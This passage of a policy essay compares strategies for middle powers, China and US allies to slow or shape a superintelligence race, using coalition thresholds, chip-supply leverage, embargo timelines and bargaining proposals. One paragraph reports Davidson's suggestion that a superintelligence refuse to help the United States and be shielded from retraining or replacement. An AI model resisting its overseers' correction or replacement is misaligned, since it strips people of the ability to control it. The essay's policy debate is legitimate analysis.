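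A Chinese-led agreement could include a rule on open weights that binds Chinese developers, which no American-led agreement can offer. China registers algorithms and regulates AI services closely, so it could require its developers to test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks before publishing it. If Beijing applied such a rule through WAICO, it would protect the whole world, including the United States. The rule would conflict with China's promise to share AI freely, but members might accept it more readily from Beijing than from Washington, provided the tests were narrow and most models passed.

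WAICO would have much less influence on American developers. It could not cut off their chip supply, since the chips are American designs, and Huawei makes too few to supply a large coalition. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington hurried to prepare a counteroffer. Such competition may lower prices for Egypt, but it also makes safety conditions harder for either side to attach, because the buyer can turn to the other.

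China's main leverage over the United States is its supply of rare earths and data-centre components. Beijing could in principle demand that the United States adopt AI safety rules in exchange for them. So far it has used this leverage to win lower tariffs and looser export controls, and the looser controls would help Chinese developers move faster.

A Chinese-led slowdown would not delay the frontier. If Chinese developers went to half pace for a year while Americans kept going, the gap would widen from seven months to 13. But Washington could then slow its own developers for longer without losing the lead, because on Amodei's reasoning the size of the lead limits how long they can slow down. Each power could therefore make restraint easier for the other. China would have to move first and trust Washington to respond, although Trump has refused to slow down. Enodo Economics doubts that either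 government will sign anything that locks in the other's advantage, and a Chinese slowdown would lock in America's.

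## A coalition of middle powers with both outside

Middle powers could also try to stop the race themselves, without waiting for the United States or China to lead. Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Eva B and colleagues propose a treaty to do this in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. Scholars disagree about what makes a country a middle power, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. Here the term covers any country with economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI, from Norway to India.

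The proposal starts from the view that a middle power acting alone can neither afford to compete in the AI race nor persuade a superpower to stop. A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power would then be left with what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", siding with a superpower and hoping that the superpower respects its ally's sovereignty after winning. Even a loyal superpower would decide by itself how much risk to take with a system it might not be able to control.

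### Penalties that rise with each breach

The treaty would take its rules on training, chips and inspections from an existing plan, such as the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Amadori and colleagues add a way of pushing outsiders to accept those rules. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of their AI services. They would also agree on a list of red lines in AI research and attach a penalty to each. As an outsider crossed more dangerous lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would also recognise the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

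All members would impose each penalty together. An outsider would then know in advance what penalty a breach would bring, and any retaliation would fall on the whole group instead of on whichever government acted first.

None of this would take effect until the signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to act without bearing the burden or provoking anyone. The Montreal Protocol delayed its trade bans in a similar way.

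Amadori and colleagues expect each new member after that to draw in others, because staying outside becomes more damaging as the coalition grows. At some point, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the one left outside would face isolation from the rest of the world. They stress that this depends on timing, and concede that even complete isolation may not stop a superpower that already believes superintelligence is within reach.

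### Reaching 20% twice

The governments that signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI are the most obvious candidates for such a treaty. The table first combines them with all 27 members of the European Union, because the European Commission also signed, and then adds five other countries one at a time. It uses 2025 estimates of GDP at market exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund and of population from the United Nations. World GDP was about $117 trillion and world population about 8.2 billion, so the thresholds are roughly $23.4 trillion and 1.65 billion people.

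| Coalition | GDP, $ trillion | Share of world GDP | Population, billion | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September signatories and the whole EU | 29.4 | 25% | 0.78 | 9% |
| + India | 33.5 | 29% | 2.24 | 27% |
| + Japan | 37.8 | 32% | 2.36 | 29% |
| + South Korea | 39.7 | 34% | 2.42 | 29% |
| + Brazil | 41.9 | 36% | 2.63 | 32% |
| + Indonesia | 43.4 | 37% | 2.91 | 35% |

The population threshold is much harder to meet than the GDP threshold, which the first group already passes. That group has less than half the people it needs, though adding India alone would be enough. If India refused and Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Indonesia all joined, the coalition would have about a third of world GDP but only 17.6% of the population, and it would still need a country as large as Nigeria or Pakistan.

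India would therefore have great bargaining power, much as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to ratify it. India's record is not encouraging. It has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years, it did not sign the September call, and in October 2025 it voted to delay the shipping carbon price that it had supported in April.

The coalition is also less certain to meet the GDP threshold than it appears. The Commission's signature on a non-binding call does not commit the 27 EU governments, and EU sanctions need the agreement of all of them. Only eight EU countries signed in their own right. A coalition of those eight and the twelve signatories outside the EU would have about 15% of world GDP, or only 19% with India. France and Italy, which did not sign, are therefore important to reaching the threshold. The drafters would have to specify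 how to measure GDP. Europe's share is smaller at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, and even the larger group would then be close to the threshold.

A population threshold makes the treaty look more legitimate, since 20 rich countries could otherwise start an embargo on behalf of everyone, but it adds little to the pressure on a frontier power. With India and all 27 EU members, the September signatories would meet both conditions, but they would include only the Netherlands among the countries with the most control over the chip supply chain. The Montreal Protocol used a share of global consumption of CFCs, the chemicals it restricted. An AI treaty could likewise require its members together to make a certain share of the world's advanced chips, memory or chipmaking machines. It should not list required suppliers by name, as the 1996 nuclear test ban did with 44 states.

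### Which chip controls members would hold

A single missing input can stop chip production at many points. Chipmaking can take more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Middle powers supply several of the inputs that are hardest to replace, including South Korean memory, Dutch lithography machines with German mirrors and lasers, and Japanese materials. Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers, and Japanese companies are also important suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits on wafers.

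The table gives rough estimates of how soon each control would affect American AI developers.

| Control | Who holds it | When American developers would feel it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | Taiwan | Within months | Taiwan relies on American military support |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months | Micron, an American company, also makes it |
| Wafers and photoresists | Japan | When stocks run out | Buyers can look for other suppliers |
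| Lithography machines | Netherlands | After a year or more, sooner if servicing stops | The machines contain American parts |

The September call's signatories hold only the last of these controls, which is the slowest. Adding Japan and South Korea would give the coalition two more. The fastest control would require Taiwan to join, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and has more to fear from losing American protection than almost any other government.

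**American parts and American law.** The United States can interfere with every control in the table. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source that its American subsidiary makes in San Diego, and chip and memory plants in Taiwan and South Korea use American equipment and design software. If the United States withheld spare parts, it could slow production in a member country long before that country's embargo slowed American AI.

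American export law only partly limits the threats middle powers can make. Under the Commerce Department rules on foreign-made equipment that Brookings describes, Washington can forbid the Netherlands to sell a machine to China, but it cannot order the Netherlands to sell one to an American company. The same rules would block a threat by middle powers to supply China instead.

The coalition would put pressure on China mostly by tightening existing limits, because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict sales of chipmaking equipment there. For instance, it could refuse to service older Dutch and Japanese machines. China could do little to disrupt the supply of lithography machines, but it could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which the coalition's carmakers and defence companies need.

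An embargo stops new chips from arriving but leaves existing ones running. Suppose that American computing power would otherwise double every year and that the coalition cut off all new chips. After one year, American developers would have half the computing power they had expected, and after two years a quarter. The Institute for Progress estimates, as discussed earlier, that each doubling of computing power adds about three months of lead. The embargo would therefore put American developers about three months behind schedule after one year and about six months after two.

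The real effect could be larger, because chips also fail, or smaller, because the American government could move chips from everyday services to frontier training. Either way, a two-year embargo that every supplier observed would delay the United States by roughly its present lead over China. That would be a small gain for the members, who would have lost their largest foreign chip customers.

Earlier export restrictions suggest that supplies can last longer than expected. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for photoresists and two other chipmaking materials sold to South Korea. Korean companies drew on their stocks, bought photoresist made in Belgium and helped domestic suppliers to expand. Chip production did not stop, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Japan was acting alone and still allowed some shipments, so a united coalition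 would restrict supply more effectively. But American customers cut off by a photoresist maker would have a reason to pay a competitor to replace it.

Some penalties would work faster because they do not depend on chips. A ban on American AI services would immediately reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Several signatories, including Ireland and the United Arab Emirates, also host American-owned data centres, and their governments could cut off power to them. But businesses in member countries would immediately lose the same services, and Washington could retaliate just as quickly by ending access to American models and cloud computing throughout the coalition.

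### Would one superpower join to isolate the other?

With all five added countries, the coalition would account for about 37% of world GDP. Adding China would raise that to 54%, and adding the United States instead would raise it to 63%. In either case, isolation would be a serious threat to the power left outside, at least on paper.

A superpower that joined would also have to stop its own race to superintelligence. It would gain from isolating its rival only if the coalition could stop that rival before the rival built superintelligence. If the United States joined and halted while seven months ahead, the coalition would control nearly the whole chip supply chain, but Chinese developers could keep using the chips they had and might catch up before the shortage became severe. To join, American leaders would have to be very confident in the embargo or believe that continuing was more dangerous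 than falling behind.

China might find the offer more attractive, since it trails in AI and would lose less from a worldwide halt. But its membership would help the coalition less. The United States designs most AI chips, and Taiwan would be unlikely to join a Chinese embargo against it. Germany, Canada and Japan would also have to side with Beijing in an economic war against their main ally. The United States could make the coalition effective, but it has the most to lose by joining.

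One way round this is conditional membership. A superpower could sign, open its data centres to inspectors and promise to halt on the day its rival did the same. That would avoid a one-sided halt, but it would leave the coalition waiting for both powers to agree, when the coalition was supposed to make their agreement unnecessary.

*The Three Filters*, a later work by Amadori, gives another reason for caution. He says he is very confident that a superpower expecting to lose the race would commit open acts of war, perhaps by attacking its rival's power grid or invading. If he is right, isolating the last holdout would be dangerous. The holdout could avoid losing by joining the coalition, because then nobody would build superintelligence. But its leaders would have to trust inspections enough to give up the race when they felt most threatened.

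### Objections and replies

Amadori and colleagues published a summary on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. One objection readers raised to the penalties was that leaders in Washington or Beijing who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage.

Amadori called this reasonable and said the treaty includes more extreme measures for that reason. He said he would be surprised if governments assembled the coalition early enough to avoid needing them. He hoped that harsh economic measures would at least slow the two programmes and give members time to prepare stronger deterrents.

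The reply concedes that the economic part of the plan may only buy time. How much time depends on the stockpiles described above, and a few months would hardly be enough for forty governments to agree on anything stronger. Leaders might also give way sooner than the critics expect. Voters would immediately notice an embargo by a third of the world economy, whereas the benefits of superintelligence would be uncertain and years away. An American president facing an election might give up a good deal of AI progress to end the embargo.

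The other objection was that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make an early exit attractive. Amadori accepted that the first version of the proposal had not dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He wrote that, in the end, governments must deeply believe in the danger. He thought it would be difficult to tempt a country to leave if its leaders expected that, even in the best case, a victorious United States would dismantle their state.

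Penalties for leaving would help after a country had joined, but they would also make cautious governments less willing to sign. A compensation fund might work better. Suppose that the coalition consisted of the September signatories, the whole EU and India, and that the United States imposed losses on Canada worth 5% of its GDP, or about $115 billion a year. Canada sends more than two-thirds of its goods exports to the United States, so it would be an obvious target. The other members have a combined GDP of about $31 trillion, so they could make good the whole loss for

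$0.115 trillion ÷ $31 trillion = about 0.4% of their GDP.

That is expensive but affordable. The fund would fail if Washington hit every member equally hard, because no unharmed members would be left to pay into it. It would also have to keep paying out for years.

American pressure may already be starting. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity. The letter describes joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, as a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Its immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but it does not name China, and its wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. The EU, Japan and South Korea all belong to Pax Silica. The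 department had not confirmed whether it would send the letter.

*GPS-Bench*, a 2026 study, offers a small amount of weak evidence on how suppliers might align. Language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups in the dispute over the 2022 American chip controls. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which spanned the divide between the United States and China. The swing states, which included the toolmakers' home countries, Taiwan, the EU and India, joined the Western side. However, the models were imitating past behaviour, and the study did not offer them a coalition against both powers.

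In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht attributes the proposal to the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI. He credits it with an honest account of what stopping the superpowers would take, but treats it as proof that the aim is unrealistic. In his view, it is an all-in strategy that gives members no way to back down and rewards any that defect, and no group of governments with such different politics would accept it. He also thinks publishing such plans does harm, because middle-power governments will distrust people who ask them to sacrifice national interests for the world, and Americans will resent an attempt to regulate their economy from abroad.

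Leicht is right about the rewards for leaving early, since a member that did so could ask Washington for cheap access to the best models while the others paid for the embargo. His view that middle powers have no influence is too sweeping, because American companies have accepted European safety rules, though he would answer that those rules will survive only as long as they cost the companies little. He also admits that countries with a strong place in the chip supply chain have leverage. He calls using it economically suicidal, but thinks desperate governments might do so anyway if AI ruined their economies. The proposal tries to plan for a similar situation, so the disagreement may be less about whether middle powers should have such a plan than about whether they should make it before or during a crisis.

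Part of the disagreement is about what governments believe. A government convinced that superintelligence would probably kill its citizens has no national interest that outweighs stopping it. But one that mainly fears losing its independence has other choices. It might decide, for instance, that its own nuclear arsenal would be cheaper and more reliable than a coalition, though building one would be worse for everyone. Amadori thinks public campaigns can change beliefs, because most people do not yet know that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.

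ControlAI has sought action from the United States as well as from middle powers. In June 2026 its founder, Andrea Miotti, asked the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an international agreement. He argued in *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* that better algorithms and chips could, within a few years, make dangerous projects small enough to escape monitoring. The same trend would weaken a middle-power embargo, because an outsider would need fewer new chips each year.

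### Bargaining with the United States

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought advises liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to bargain with the United States over their help instead of withholding it. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, and fears that this could leave the United States with nearly all of the world's economic output. But he thinks China might still win the race, so the United States needs its allies' chips, diplomacy and military support. In return, he says, allies should demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

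Davidson wants allies to make themselves hard for the United States to abandon. They could host data centres for frontier companies in exchange for guaranteed access, invest heavily in those companies and use their models widely. He admits that access is hard to guarantee. An American order in June 2026 showed why when it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. He therefore suggests that allies keep a relationship with China as a fallback and be ready to send it chips and chipmaking machines if Washington cuts them off. Later, they might ask for kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

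Davidson's last safeguard is that the superintelligence should refuse to help the United States overpower other countries. This would let America grow rich without threatening anyone, but he recognizes that it would require a large concession. Washington would have to be permanently unable to retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one, and so would give up political and military power to an AI. Allies would also struggle to verify that Washington couldn't do either.

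The bargain could begin immediately with a single government, which is a great advantage over a treaty that needs India. It also exposes a problem for the coalition, because Washington would offer the same bargain to a member it wanted to draw out of the coalition. But the bargain does not reduce the danger that superintelligence escapes control, and allies who bargain by helping the United States win the AI race may shorten the time available to make it safe. The fallback of selling Dutch chipmaking machines to China is also weaker than it sounds, because the machines contain American parts and American export rules can block the sales.

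The choice also appears in milder forms. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, writing for Carnegie in February 2026, advise middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies, where they think these countries could lead. Leicht adds that because middle powers cannot regulate the models, they should protect themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI. Such defences are useful whichever superpower wins, though they would not stop a system that nobody could control.

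### Pooling technology and purchasing

In a September 2026 report, Brookings proposes a more independent approach that it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan and South Korea would build enough of their own AI to have a choice of suppliers, and would still buy from Americans where that made sense. Brookings recommends concentrating on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where governments care about who controls the technology as well as its price. China is a strong competitor in factory automation, and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

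Governments could finance much of this through purchases they already make. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. If they committed 1% of that to the coalition's products, suppliers could count on €20 billion in orders a year. By comparison, the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion in total for a new network of large AI computing centres. European, Japanese and South Korean companies could bid for one another's public contracts on equal terms. Trade rules limit discrimination against suppliers outside the coalition, but they include security exceptions.

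Members would gain access to shared computers and models in proportion to what they contributed, so a country that left would lose access to something it had helped build. The report cites Airbus, the European aircraft maker, which succeeded because one company was responsible for delivering planes and customers had placed firm orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. A safety coalition's testing laboratory would likewise need a budget and a director responsible for delivering results.

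The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a related case for "bridge powers" to develop advanced AI together, also citing Airbus. Such projects would give members experts, computing power and models of their own, which would make them harder to bully. But another developer near the frontier would also be another competitor in the race that Amadori and colleagues want to stop. Brookings' narrower focus on hospitals and railways largely avoids that problem.

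Pooling is slow. Noetra, Japan's national project for robotics models, plans its first major model for around 2028 and a more advanced one for around 2030. The EU does not expect its first large centres to open until about mid-2028. By then a frontier power could have developed several generations of models. The benefits of pooling come later and are economic, so they would help members resist pressure in a future dispute but would not slow anyone's AI development in the current one.

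### Drawing both powers in

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) argues that middle powers must build the institutions that the United States and China will not. He wants new agencies with well-paid experts, shared evaluation systems and common rules. He suggests as a model CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost of machines that none could easily afford alone.

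Capri also advises middle powers to deal directly with American AI companies, since several of the companies' leaders have asked for regulation, and to keep channels to the US and Chinese governments open through universities and charities. Countries could join many AI safety groups at once, as they do with trade agreements. Capri expects distrust of Beijing to lead middle powers to work with Silicon Valley first, but he insists that they keep trying to involve both powers, because what happens in the United States and China will largely determine the risk.

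This strategy asks less of its members than the others do. It would not provoke an embargo or require a country to choose a side, but it also gives members no way to make a frontier power do anything. Company leaders who ask for rules today can change their minds, and their governments can overrule them. The Paris declaration of November 2026 came close to what Capri recommends. OpenAI and Anthropic were among its first signatories, but the United States and China were not.
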